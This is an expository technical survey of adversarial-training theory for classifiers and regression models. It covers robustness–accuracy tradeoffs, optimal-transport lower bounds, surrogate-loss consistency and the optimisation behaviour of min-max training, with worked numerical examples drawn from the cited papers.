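*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) computes how much robustness and standard accuracy a model can have together. The inputs have independent standard Gaussian features, the targets are w₀·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the attacker's perturbations are bounded in ℓ2 norm. The standard risk is the expected squared error on a new input, and the robust risk is the expected squared error after the worst allowed perturbation of that input.

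For a model w, the residual on a new input is Gaussian with variance s² = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖². Its average absolute value is √(2/π)·s, about 0.80s. Taking the expectation of (|r| + ε‖w‖)² gives

standard risk = s²

robust risk = s² + 2√(2/π) · ε s‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

The standard and robust risks depend on the model only through its distance from the true coefficients w₀ and its length. Suppose w₀ has length 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The true coefficients then have a standard risk of 1 and a robust risk of 2.05. Always predicting zero gives 2 for both, so it does slightly better than the true coefficients under attack. Shrinking the true coefficients to 52% of their size gives the lowest possible robust risk, 1.76, but raises the standard risk to 1.23. Javanmard and colleagues proved that shrinking w₀ by varying amounts traces the best trade-off any linear model can achieve, even with unlimited data. Whether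 image classifiers face a similar unavoidable trade-off is disputed.

With finite data, the distance and the length depend on the whole random matrix X. Javanmard and colleagues found the limits of both with the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, a Gaussian comparison theorem that extends an inequality Yehoram Gordon published in 1988.

1. Use the formula for the worst-case squared loss to remove the attacker.
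2. Rewrite training as a minimisation over z, a rescaled copy of w − w₀, and a maximisation over an auxiliary vector u, so that X appears only in the term uᵀXz.
3. Replace that term by ‖z‖(g·u) + ‖u‖(h·z), where g and h are vectors of independent Gaussian numbers. The theorem guarantees that the new problem has the same limiting distance and length as the old one.
4. Since g and h now enter only through averages that settle to constants, reduce the problem to one in five scalar variables and solve it numerically.

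Step 3 replaces an n × d matrix of random numbers with n + d random numbers. The theorem requires a convex problem and a Gaussian matrix, and both conditions hold for the adversarial squared loss with Gaussian features.

The predicted curves closely matched models trained by gradient descent with 1,000 features. Each curve shows how standard and robust risk change together as the training radius varies and the test radius stays fixed. As n/d grows, the curves approach the best achievable trade-off, and Javanmard and colleagues proved that they converge to it.

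The effect of adversarial training on clean predictions also depends on the sample size. With fewer examples than features, small and moderate training radii lower the standard risk, because shrinking the coefficients suppresses noise that the model would otherwise fit. This benefit fades as data accumulate. At ten examples per feature, the standard risk barely changes at first as the radius increases, and then it rises. With this much data, there is little noise left to suppress, so shrinkage mainly moves the coefficients away from their true values.

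Overparameterisation has a less regular effect. In ordinary least squares, the standard risk peaks near d = n, where the model first fits its training data exactly, and falls again as more features are added (double descent). Javanmard and colleagues found the same pattern under adversarial training, but a larger radius moves the peak to a higher ratio d/n. This fits Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold, which rose with the number of features in their simulations, so at a larger radius a model needs more features before interpolation becomes the best choice.

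These formulas also give the gap between training and test performance. With twice as many features as examples, and σ and the length of w₀ still equal to 1, the minimum-norm interpolator has a squared length of 1.5 and a standard risk of 2.5 in the proportional limit. At ε = 0.1, its robust loss is only 0.015 on the training data, but its robust risk is 2.82. Adversarial training returns this model whenever the training radius is below the threshold. Almost all of the train-test gap is ordinary overfitting, which would occur without an attacker. The linear model therefore reproduces a large gap, but not the most puzzling feature of the CIFAR-10 results, which is that the networks failed mostly under attack.

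### Classification with structured features

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) extended proportional asymptotics to classifiers under maximum-norm and ℓ2 attacks. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024), Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues studied which parts of the data a defender should protect. They divided the features into blocks that can differ in variance, influence on the label, and exposure to attack. The trainer chooses how strongly to defend each block, so the training perturbations may have a different shape from the attacker's. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it remains correlated after an attack.

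The robust error is the standard error plus the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that the attacker can push across its decision boundary. With noise-free labels, the standard error is the angle between w and the true weights w₀ divided by 180°, where the angle is measured in a way that accounts for the features' variances. The boundary error is an integral that depends on the same angle and on the length of w, measured in a norm determined by the attack. Tanner and colleagues obtained these quantities from eight equations, which they derived by tracking an iterative algorithm instead of using the Gaussian comparison theorem.

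Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and an ℓ2 attacker has radius 0.1. A classifier 30° away from the true weights has a standard error of 16.7% and a boundary error of 4.3%, so its robust error is about 21%. The true weights have no standard error, but their boundary error is 8.0%, because that share of inputs lies within 0.1 of the true boundary. Reducing the angle to the true weights lowers the standard error but raises the boundary error.

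Tanner and colleagues proved that, when all features are alike, both errors of an adversarially trained linear classifier differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times d/n, whatever the training radius. Adversarial training therefore has little effect once data are plentiful. Regression behaves differently because shrinking the coefficients changes its predictions, whereas multiplying a classifier's weights by a positive constant leaves its predicted labels unchanged.

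With two equally useful blocks of features, one robust and one fragile, the choice of defence still matters however large the sample. Protecting the fragile block more strongly lowers the boundary error but raises the standard error, so their sum, the robust error, can rise or fall. Tanner and colleagues derived a condition under which doing so lowers the robust error, and it always holds if the attack is weak enough. A uniform defence did well because robust features have larger margins, so it mostly affects the fragile ones. They found similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

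A defender can protect directions orthogonal to the true weights without losing accuracy. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and training on a finite sample has produced w = (1, 0.4). An attacker who can alter only the second feature can reduce the margin by 0.4ε. Setting the second weight to zero defeats this attack completely and also improves the classifier. Tanner and colleagues calculated that, with plentiful data and an attack concentrated on such orthogonal directions, a large enough training radius removes all the boundary error. If the attacker alters the first feature instead, every input whose first feature is smaller than ε in magnitude is at risk, and rescaling the weight does not help. Attacks along the true weights therefore create a trade-off, and an intermediate training radius works best.

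Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, built this distinction into the error measure by counting only attacks that leave the true score w₀·x unchanged. These attacks are orthogonal to w₀, so they can exploit only the part of w that is also orthogonal to w₀. For the classifier at 30°, this part is half the length of w, so the attacker's effective radius halves and the boundary error falls from 4.3% to 2.1%. For the true weights, the boundary error falls from 8.0% to zero. As n/d grows, the error under these attacks decreases faster than the usual robust error, but it does not reach zero at any finite ratio, because no estimator in their model recovers w₀ exactly.

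Adversarial training also differs from adding a ridge penalty. Tanner and colleagues found that the training radius affected the standard error even with the best ridge penalty. For small radii, they approximated adversarial training by ordinary training with two penalties, one on a norm of w and one on its square, the same pair that appears in the expanded squared loss. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit penalties added to the robust loss. When data were scarce, penalising the dual of the attacker's norm improved both robustness and accuracy, and the choice of penalty mattered more as the radius grew.

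### What the formulas assume, and what later work has relaxed

The proofs of the proportional formulas require Gaussian inputs, but not every result about linear models does. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' interpolation threshold holds for any data matrix of full row rank. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues defended the Gaussian assumption by citing universality results, which show that many high-dimensional linear problems have the same limiting errors for a wide range of input distributions. The assumption of independent features is easier to drop, and the 2020 classification paper and the block model both handle features with unequal variances.

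For linear models, the inner maximisation has a provably exact formula, but it contains ‖w‖\*, which is not differentiable at w = 0. In a simulation with ten features and a large radius, Xing and colleagues found that the training loss fluctuated from step to step. They replaced the attack with a slightly weaker, smooth one and proved that gradient training then converges to the lowest robust risk when n is much larger than d².

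The formulas also describe the exact minimiser of the robust loss. For linear models the problem is convex, so this minimiser can be computed, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) provides solvers that make this practical for large problems. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) instead derives equations for the risk throughout stochastic gradient descent, with inputs from two Gaussian classes whose features may be correlated. In the one-class regression case, whenever training converges, its limit solves a ridge regression problem. Each step uses a fresh example, so there is no fixed training set to overfit and no robust generalisation gap can arise.

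## Statistical view: the best robust classifier and the loss used to find it

The linear formulas assume a flat decision boundary and a finite sample. If the learner instead knows the data distribution exactly and may use any classifier, the only error left is R\*, the lowest achievable robust error. Theorists have found how large R\* is and what the classifier that reaches it looks like. They have also asked whether training would find that classifier, since training minimises a surrogate loss rather than the number of errors.

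### Matching points of opposite classes

R\* can be above zero because inputs of opposite classes may lie within 2ε of each other. For two equally common classes, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact formula, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, gave a simpler proof. A matching pairs each input of one class with an input of the other. Let D be the smallest share of pairs, over all matchings, that lie more than 2ε apart. Then

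R\* = ½ (1 − D)

Computing D is an optimal-transport problem, which means finding the minimum-cost way to move one distribution onto another. Here the cost is 1 for a pair of points more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise.

In the best matching, the share of close pairs is 1 − D, and each close pair forces at least one error, so the robust error is at least (1 − D)/2. Proving that some classifier achieves this bound requires a duality theorem. For a finite set of points, Bhagoji and colleagues note that this amounts to a classical theorem about graphs. If a line joins every two opposite-class points within 2ε of each other, the largest number of lines that share no endpoint equals the smallest number of points whose deletion removes every line. The best classifier accepts errors on those points and classifies all the others correctly.

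For example, suppose the positive points are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the negative points are at 2.5, 6 and 7, and ε = 1. The only negative point within 2 of a positive point is the one at 2.5. It is close to both 1 and 2 but can be paired with only one of them, so a matching contains at most one close pair. D is therefore 2/3 and R\* is 1/6. A classifier that labels points below 4 positive and points above 4 negative achieves R\*, because it fails only on the point at 2.5.

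With no attacker, D is the total variation distance between the two classes, a standard measure of how little they overlap, and R\* is the lowest error any classifier can achieve. Pydi and Jog proved that R\* equals one half exactly when the two classes can be matched so that the points in every pair are within 2ε of each other. In that case, no classifier does better than one that gives every input the same label.

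### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. Let μ have length 2σ, and let an ℓ2 attacker move each input by up to σ/2. The best ordinary classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. It errs when the noise towards the boundary exceeds 2σ, which happens for 2.3% of inputs. Under attack, noise above 1.5σ is enough to cause an error, and the error rate rises to 6.7%.

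To show that no other classifier does better, Bhagoji and colleagues let the attacker shift every input by ε towards the centre of the other class. The shifted classes are Gaussians centred 1.5σ on either side of the boundary, so no classifier can tell them apart with an error below 6.7%. Inputs from opposite classes that land on the same point after the shift form the close pairs of the matching. These inputs make up 13.4% of each class, which is twice the lowest error and agrees with the formula.

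In this example the same boundary is best at every radius, because the ℓ2 ball has the same shape as the noise. If the attacker uses the maximum norm instead, the best boundary can change with the radius. Suppose σ = 1 and μ has one entry of 2 and nine entries of 0.4. The best ordinary classifier uses all ten features and has an error of 1.0% without an attack. An attacker with ε = 0.5 raises its error to 12.9%. That attacker can erase any feature whose mean is below 0.5, so the best robust classifier uses only the first feature. Its error is 6.7% under attack and 2.3% without one. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that useful but fragile features arise when the attacker's norm does not fit the geometry of the data.

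### The lowest error on image data

The matching formula also applies to a set of images. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They computed the ℓ2 distance between each pair of images from opposite classes, marked the distances above 2ε, and solved the resulting matching problem. Networks trained with PGD made more errors on the same data than the minimum possible. The gap grew with the radius and was largest on CIFAR-10, where training stopped converging at ℓ2 radii above 1.5, although the two classes remained separable at much larger radii. In the maximum norm, the classes were too far apart for the bounds to be of much interest.

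R\* therefore seems likely to be small at the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and the other three terms would then account for most of the 53% robust test error. The evidence doesn't prove this, because a classifier fitted to a few thousand images can adapt to their exact positions, so the lowest error on a sample is on average no higher than the lowest error on the population. Two classes also produce fewer conflicts than ten. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to more classes and other losses.

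### Robust error as standard error plus a boundary penalty

The transport formula gives the value of R\* but says little about the shape of the classifier that reaches it. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, described the shape with an identity. Let A be the region where the classifier answers +1. Then

robust error = standard error + ε · Per(A)

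Here ε · Per(A) is the boundary error, which Tanner and colleagues computed for linear classifiers. It is the probability that an input lies within ε of the decision boundary and is either a negative input outside A or a positive input inside A. For small ε, this probability is roughly ε times the length of the boundary times the density of data along it. Dividing by ε therefore gives a weighted length, or a weighted surface area in higher dimensions, hence the name Per, for perimeter.

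In the Gaussian example with σ = 1, the density of the data at the boundary is 0.054. At ε = 0.1, the length approximation gives a boundary error of 0.54%, and the exact value is 0.60%. At ε = 0.5, it gives 2.7%, and the exact value is 4.4%, because the strips extend into regions where the data is much denser. The identity is exact at every radius.

Adversarial training thus acts as regularisation even when the classifier can take any form. The dual-norm penalty in linear regression corresponds here to a penalty on boundaries that are long and winding or that run through dense data. The best robust classifier has a higher standard error than the best ordinary one only if its boundary error is lower by at least as much. In the ten-feature example, dropping the fragile features raises standard error by 1.3 points and lowers boundary error by 7.5 points.

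Bungert and colleagues used the identity to replace the search over regions with a convex problem. They let the classifier output any value u(x) between 0 and 1 instead of a definite label, and the penalty then measures how much u varies within distance ε. Rounding a minimiser's values to 0 or 1 at a threshold gives a best robust classifier. Objectives of this form have been studied at length in image analysis. Bungert and colleagues also proved, under technical conditions, that a best robust classifier exists. Their attacker can move an input by any distance strictly less than ε, which avoids some difficulties in defining the robust error.

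### What happens as the radius shrinks

At a very small radius, the penalty matters mainly for choosing among classifiers with the same standard error. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a rectangle, with only positive labels in the left third, only negative labels in the right third, and both labels equally likely in the middle third. Any boundary inside the middle third gives the lowest standard error, however ragged it is. The penalty is smallest for a straight line across the rectangle, which is the shortest boundary that separates the two ends.

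Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, made this precise by proving that the penalty converges to the boundary length weighted by the data density as ε goes to zero. They also proved, under further conditions, that the best robust classifiers then converge to an ordinary best classifier whose boundary has the smallest weighted length. The proof covers data whose density jumps, as it does at the edges of the middle third, but it requires a bounded region in which the density never falls to zero.

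*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (October 2026) bounds the distance between the ordinary best boundary and the best robust boundary. If the ordinary boundary is smooth and the densities cross cleanly there, the robust boundary lies locally within a constant times ε of it. The order of this bound does not worsen with dimension. The paper also bounds the distance for a classifier fitted to a sample.

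*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) studies Barron functions, roughly those that very wide networks with one hidden layer can represent with moderate weights. As the attack radius shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects a function that has the lowest ordinary risk and, among such functions, minimises the sum of penalties on the size of its input gradient and on its complexity. The gradient penalty uses the dual of the attacker's norm, so training against a maximum-norm attacker favours gradients with few non-zero entries, much as the lasso favours sparse coefficients. The theorem assumes that some Barron function attains the lowest ordinary risk.

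### Why convex losses can mislead

These results concern the count of errors, which is intractable to minimise directly. Training instead uses a surrogate loss φ(y·f(x)), such as the logistic loss φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), where f(x) is a score whose sign gives the predicted label. A surrogate is consistent if, for every sequence of classifiers, the error approaches its lowest possible value whenever the average loss does. Without an attacker, a convex φ is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as the logistic loss does. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that under attack no convex loss is consistent for every distribution.

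Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes a counterexample with two identical classes, each spread evenly over a ball of radius ε. The inputs carry no information about the labels, so the lowest robust error is one half, which a classifier reaches by giving every input the same label. For a convex loss, the average of φ(t) and φ(−t) is never below φ(0), so the lowest robust loss is φ(0), or 0.693 for the logistic loss. Now define a sequence of scores, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

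f(x) = −1/k at the centre of the ball, and 1/k everywhere else

Every point of the ball is within ε of the centre, where the score is negative, so the attacker can move any positive input there. For a negative input, any point other than the centre works. The attack therefore succeeds on every input, and the robust error is 1 for every k. The robust loss is φ(−1/k), which for the logistic loss is 0.744 at k = 10 and 0.698 at k = 100, and converges to 0.693. So the loss approaches its best possible value while the robust error stays at 1.

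The failure arises because scores of 0.01 and −0.01 have nearly the same loss but opposite labels. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, pointed out that the exact minimiser avoids it. A score of zero everywhere gives every input the same label and reaches a robust error of one half. The failure occurs only in sequences of scores that approach zero, so comparing exact minimisers would miss it.

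Earlier papers on the question partly contradicted one another, and Meunier and colleagues traced some of the confusion to how those papers counted a score of zero. If zero counts as wrong for both labels, a convex loss fails even without an attacker, on a single input that carries both labels equally often. Meunier and colleagues' result counts zero as a prediction of one fixed label, so it isolates the effect of the attack.

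Frank and Niles-Weed found the exact test for consistency under every distribution. A loss passes if and only if, for some t,

½φ(t) + ½φ(−t) < φ(0)

This forces the best score for an ambiguous input away from zero, so small changes in the score can no longer flip its sign. The ordinary sigmoid loss fails because the average of φ(t) and φ(−t) is the same for every t. The shifted version φ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(t−1)) passes, since φ(0) is 0.73 but the average approaches 0.5 for large t. Meunier and colleagues had proposed such shifted losses and conjectured that they were consistent. These losses are not convex, which makes them harder to optimise. This matters less for a neural network, because the robust loss is not convex in the weights in any case. Some optimisation theorists argue that the attacker and the learner should use different losses.

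### How often the failure occurs

Frank calls the identical-classes example "fairly atypical", and an exact condition supports that judgement. Frank (2024) proved in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, when the data have a density, a convex, non-increasing loss that falls to zero is consistent for a given distribution if and only if the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Uniqueness up to degeneracy means that any two best robust classifiers differ only where the label makes no difference. Formally, if A₁ and A₂ are the positive regions of two best classifiers, every region that contains their intersection and lies inside their union must also be best.

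In the identical-classes example, "always positive" and "always negative" are both best, but many regions in between are worse, so uniqueness fails. For two Gaussians on a line with equal variances, uniqueness holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. In the example with centres 4σ apart, a convex loss is therefore safe along the line between them at any radius below 2σ. At larger radii the attacker can make the classes indistinguishable. Uniqueness holds at every radius for two Gaussians with the same mean and different variances.

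An equivalent condition is that some optimal attack leaves no probability on inputs where the two labels are equally likely. The condition can be hard to check because general methods for finding all the best robust classifiers exist only in one dimension. Frank also cites a distribution whose best ordinary classifier is unique but whose best robust classifier is not unique at any positive radius. It is not known which well-behaved distributions satisfy the condition.

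Consistency describes only a limit, so it gives no guarantee for a classifier whose loss is merely close to the lowest. Frank's 2025 paper supplies bounds for that case. The simplest applies when the lowest robust error is zero:

robust error ≤ robust loss / φ(0)

If an attacker can make the classifier misclassify an input, the score at the perturbed input is zero or has the wrong sign, so the worst-case loss is at least φ(0). For the logistic loss, φ(0) = ln 2, so a robust loss of 0.1 guarantees a robust error of at most 14.4%. The data distribution does not need a density, and the condition on the lowest robust error holds whenever the classes are more than 2ε apart.

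A second bound allows for noisy labels. Suppose that, under some attack that is optimal for the surrogate loss, the probability of a positive label is always at least c away from one half. The robust error then exceeds R\* by at most a constant times the amount by which the robust loss exceeds its minimum. With the logistic loss and c = 0.25, the constant is about 20, so a robust loss within 0.001 of its minimum guarantees a robust error within two percentage points of R\*. The constant rises to about 520 at c = 0.05 and grows without bound as c approaches zero.

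Frank's most general bound needs only uniqueness and a density. It depends on how much probability the optimal attack places on points where the two classes are almost equally likely, and for the two Gaussians it weakens as ε approaches half the distance between the means. Nobody knows whether these bounds are the best possible.

If image classes are as well separated as the matching experiments suggest, inconsistency is an unlikely cause of CIFAR-10's gap. However, the consistency guarantee applies to the loss on the population, and a network with a low robust loss on its training set may have a high one on new images. The guarantee also assumes that the loss is minimised over all possible classifiers. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) notes that a lower surrogate loss need not mean fewer errors, citing a 2012 result in which the classifier with the lowest convex loss in its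 class is almost always wrong, although another classifier in the class is almost always right. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) therefore proves bounds for restricted classes of classifiers, including for smooth adversarial losses with several labels.

### Estimating the lowest risk from a sample

In practice a statistician has a sample and not the distribution, and can compute only the lowest adversarial risk on that sample. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved in September how this estimate fluctuates. Their attacker has no fixed radius but pays a cost for each move, such as (distance/ε)^p for some p greater than 1. The adversarial risk is the highest expected error that the attacker can cause, minus the attacker's total cost. Write R̂ for its lowest value on a sample of n examples, over all possible classifiers. Their first central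 limit theorem states that, for large n,

√n · (R̂ − E[R̂]) is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and variance Var[g(x, y)]

The function g comes from the dual of the transport problem and assigns a value to each labelled input. If g has a standard deviation of 0.2, an estimate of the risk from 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.002. Estimating the variance of g therefore gives a margin of error for the estimated risk.

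That margin surrounds the average estimate, not the true risk, and the average estimate tends to be too low because the classifier adapts to the sample. Kim and Kwon's second theorem removes this bias by adding random noise to the inputs. The resulting Gaussian limit is centred on the true lowest risk of the noisy population, so it supports a confidence interval for that risk but not for the risk on the original inputs.

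Both theorems exclude the attacker of standard adversarial training, who can move an input any distance up to ε without penalty but no further, although a large p approximates this hard limit. Kim and Kwon explain why with three equally common classes, one at each of the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and an ℓ1 attacker with ε = 1. The attacker can move all three to the origin, so the lowest robust error is 2/3. If the third point moves outwards by any amount, however small, the attacker can confuse only the other two classes, and the error drops to 1/3. Sampling error can cause such jumps.

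The theorems also require g to be unique. Kim and Kwon proved this for two classes that have densities on connected regions, if the attacker does not pair off all the data of one class with the other. For more than two classes, they assume it. The second theorem also requires sufficiently smooth noise and data whose tails are not too heavy.

Kim and Kwon also bound the excess adversarial risk of a classifier fitted to a sample of size n. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, their bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). This factor is 0.996 for CIFAR-10's dimension and sample size. For bounded data that effectively occupy fewer than d dimensions, the rate depends on that smaller number instead.

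## Optimisation view: whether training lowers the robust loss

The statistical results assume that training finds a minimiser of the robust loss, but adversarial training takes many small steps and may never reach one. Linear models avoid this problem because their robust loss is convex. A neural network's loss is not convex in the weights, so training may get stuck. It is also not concave in the input, so the attack may miss the worst perturbation.

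Optimisation theorists ask whether a single weight update lowers the robust loss, and whether many updates bring it close to zero.

### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

Take one training example and write F for its worst-case loss as a function of the weights:

F(θ) = max { L(θ, x′, y) : x′ in B(x) }

Differentiating F looks difficult, because the worst-case input may change when the trainer changes θ. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1966 gives the answer. It requires a closed and bounded perturbation set, and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights, ∇L, is continuous in both θ and x′. If θ starts to move in a direction h, F changes at the rate

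F′(θ; h) = max { h · ∇L(θ, x\*, y) : x\* is a worst-case input at θ }

If there is only one worst-case input, F has an ordinary gradient, equal to ∇L at that input. The trainer can then hold the attacked input fixed while computing the weight gradient, as in step 6 of the training loop.

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary in 2017. They argued that a step against the loss gradient at any worst-case input the attacker returns lowers F, provided the gradient is not zero. Their proof sets h equal to that gradient. Danskin's formula then gives F′(θ; h) ≥ h · h > 0, so F rises along h, and they concluded that it falls along −h.

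The last step fails when several worst-case inputs tie. F then has a kink, and the derivatives in Danskin's formula are one-sided, so the rate along −h is not simply the negative of the rate along h. It is

F′(θ; −h) = max { −h · ∇L(θ, x\*, y) : x\* is a worst-case input at θ }

which is positive if the gradient at any tied input points against h.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary. The failure can be shown with two weights. Suppose an attacker can choose between two inputs whose losses, up to a constant, are θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂. At θ = (0, 0) both losses are zero. The gradient of the first is (1, 2), so a gradient descent step on it with learning rate s leads to θ = (−s, −2s). The first loss falls to −5s, but the second rises to 3s, so the maximum rises from 0 to 3s. This happens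 for every s > 0, so a smaller learning rate does not help. A step to (−s, 0) would have lowered both losses.

Volkan Cevher, a co-author of the refutation, gives an even simpler example in his lecture notes, *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The loss is θx′ and the attacker may choose any x′ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is F(θ) = |θ|. Its minimum is at θ = 0, but the gradient there at the worst-case input x′ = 1 is 1, so any step against that gradient increases the robust loss.

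### Why training curves fall anyway

Mądry and colleagues plotted the robust training loss of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and it fell steadily. Such curves are compatible with the corollary being false, because a run can lower the loss overall even if some of its steps raise it. In the two-weight example, the second input has the higher loss after the first step, with gradient (1, −2). Another step of size s leads to (−2s, 0), where both losses equal −2s. Together, the two steps lower the maximum by 2s.

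If the loss is convex in the weights, stepping against its gradient at any one worst-case input, with suitably shrinking step sizes, converges to the minimum robust loss. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this classical guarantee does not apply to it.

Exact ties are rare, but near ties have a similar effect on steps of ordinary size. At θ = (0, 0.01), only the first input is worst, so its gradient is the true gradient of F. But any step with s above about 0.013 raises the maximum, because it overshoots the kink.

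Near ties appear to be common in real networks. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses were nearly the same, although the endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, also report that perturbations from different starts stayed well apart while their losses clustered. The similar losses suggested that any run of PGD finds an attack about as strong as the best one available. But they also mean that several inputs often nearly tie for the highest loss, and the corollary can fail in that case. How much this matters depends on the weight gradients at those inputs. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers one loss lowers the others too.

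The argument from Danskin's theorem has a second gap, because PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues suggested applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the global one. This justifies a step that reduces the worst loss in that region (when the maximum there is unique), but the worst loss over the whole perturbation set may still rise. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a poor solution to the inner problem can make the weight update misleading. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), the gradient is zero and the weights do not change if the search returns an input with a margin above 1, even though another allowed input may have a large loss.

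Liang and colleagues ran the searches in AutoAttack for far more iterations than the default on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs. In most cases, the default would have stopped the search before it found its best value, which suggests that searches often end too soon. Training usually allows each search only seven to ten steps.

### A step that lowers every tied loss

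Latorre and colleagues proposed an update called Danskin's descent direction (DDi), which uses several attacked inputs at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes the procedure for a batch of training examples.

1. Run PGD from M different random starts, to get M attacked copies of the batch.
2. Compute the weight gradient of the average loss on each copy. Call these gradients g₁ to g_M.
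3. Among all weighted averages of the gradients, find the shortest vector v.
4. Scale v to length 1 and take a step against it.

The shortest average v satisfies v · gₘ ≥ ‖v‖² for every m, so unless v is zero, a small enough step against it lowers the loss on every copy. In the two-weight example, the shortest average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), and a small step against it lowers both losses. The computation takes about M times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and its guarantee covers only the M copies, though the true set of worst-case inputs may be infinite.

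On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that training was more stable. This held for the kind of network their theory covers, with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside a network using statistics of the current batch). But they reported that ordinary PGD training was still better for networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and that current theory could not explain why. Cevher concluded that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

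A later experiment with text shows that such gains can largely disappear when the attack is adapted to the model. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applied DDi to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Under PWWS, an attack that substitutes words, the model kept 61.1% accuracy, against 20.4% for an ordinarily trained one. But its average confidence was above 99.9% on clean and attacked reviews alike, which gave the attack little information for choosing substitutions. When the attacker rescaled the model's confidence to a realistic level, generated attacks against the rescaled version and used them on the original model, accuracy dropped to 23.1%.

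The scaling in step 4 caused the overconfidence, which also appeared in ordinary training with the same scaling but not in DDi without it. Some of the gain may be real, since the model kept 31.2% accuracy after the correction with seven PGD steps per attack instead of three. The experiment does not test the CIFAR-10 results, but it shows that a steeper robustness curve needs checking against an attack adapted to the model.

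### Adversarial training as a game

The min-max objective also describes a game between the attacker and the defender, who chooses the weights. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A natural way to look for an equilibrium is for the players to take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that training can fail to lower the robust loss even for a linear classifier. In its model, feature j has mean yμⱼ for label y, and the features are independent given the label. The defender minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε, and a feature is non-robust if |μⱼ| ≤ ε.

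Suppose a feature has μⱼ = 0.1 and the radius is ε = 0.25. If its weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.25y, and the feature's mean becomes −0.15y. The defender then refits the classifier to the attacked data, which makes the weight zero or negative. If the new weight is negative, the attacker adds 0.25y instead, the mean becomes 0.35y, and the next refit makes the weight zero or positive. Balcan and colleagues proved that, with enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the weights keep changing by a fixed amount and never converge.

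A robust equilibrium nevertheless exists. The attacker shifts the non-robust feature by only −0.1y, which brings its mean to zero for both labels. The feature is then useless, so the defender gives it zero weight, and at zero weight the attacker gains nothing by moving it differently. Every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to every non-robust feature.

The defender can find that classifier by putting the dual-norm formula for the worst case into the loss and minimising the result directly. In a simulation with 10,000 training examples, Balcan and colleagues found that alternating best replies produced a classifier with perfect clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. Direct minimisation produced a robust classifier.

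The proof assumes that the defender refits the whole model before each new attack. Ordinary adversarial training instead makes one small weight update per attack. In this linear model, that amounts to gradient descent on the convex worst-case loss, except where the loss is not differentiable, and it converges if the step sizes shrink suitably. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason to avoid training for a long time on a fixed set of adversarial examples.

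Training can oscillate even with small steps. Cheng's *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* (2024) derives approximate equations for a multi-step attack in a simple setting. They predict that adversarial training amplifies the influence of examples with large gradients and of the loss's curvature with respect to the weights. High curvature makes a given learning rate more likely to overshoot, so the weights swing back and forth.

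### Giving the attacker a different goal

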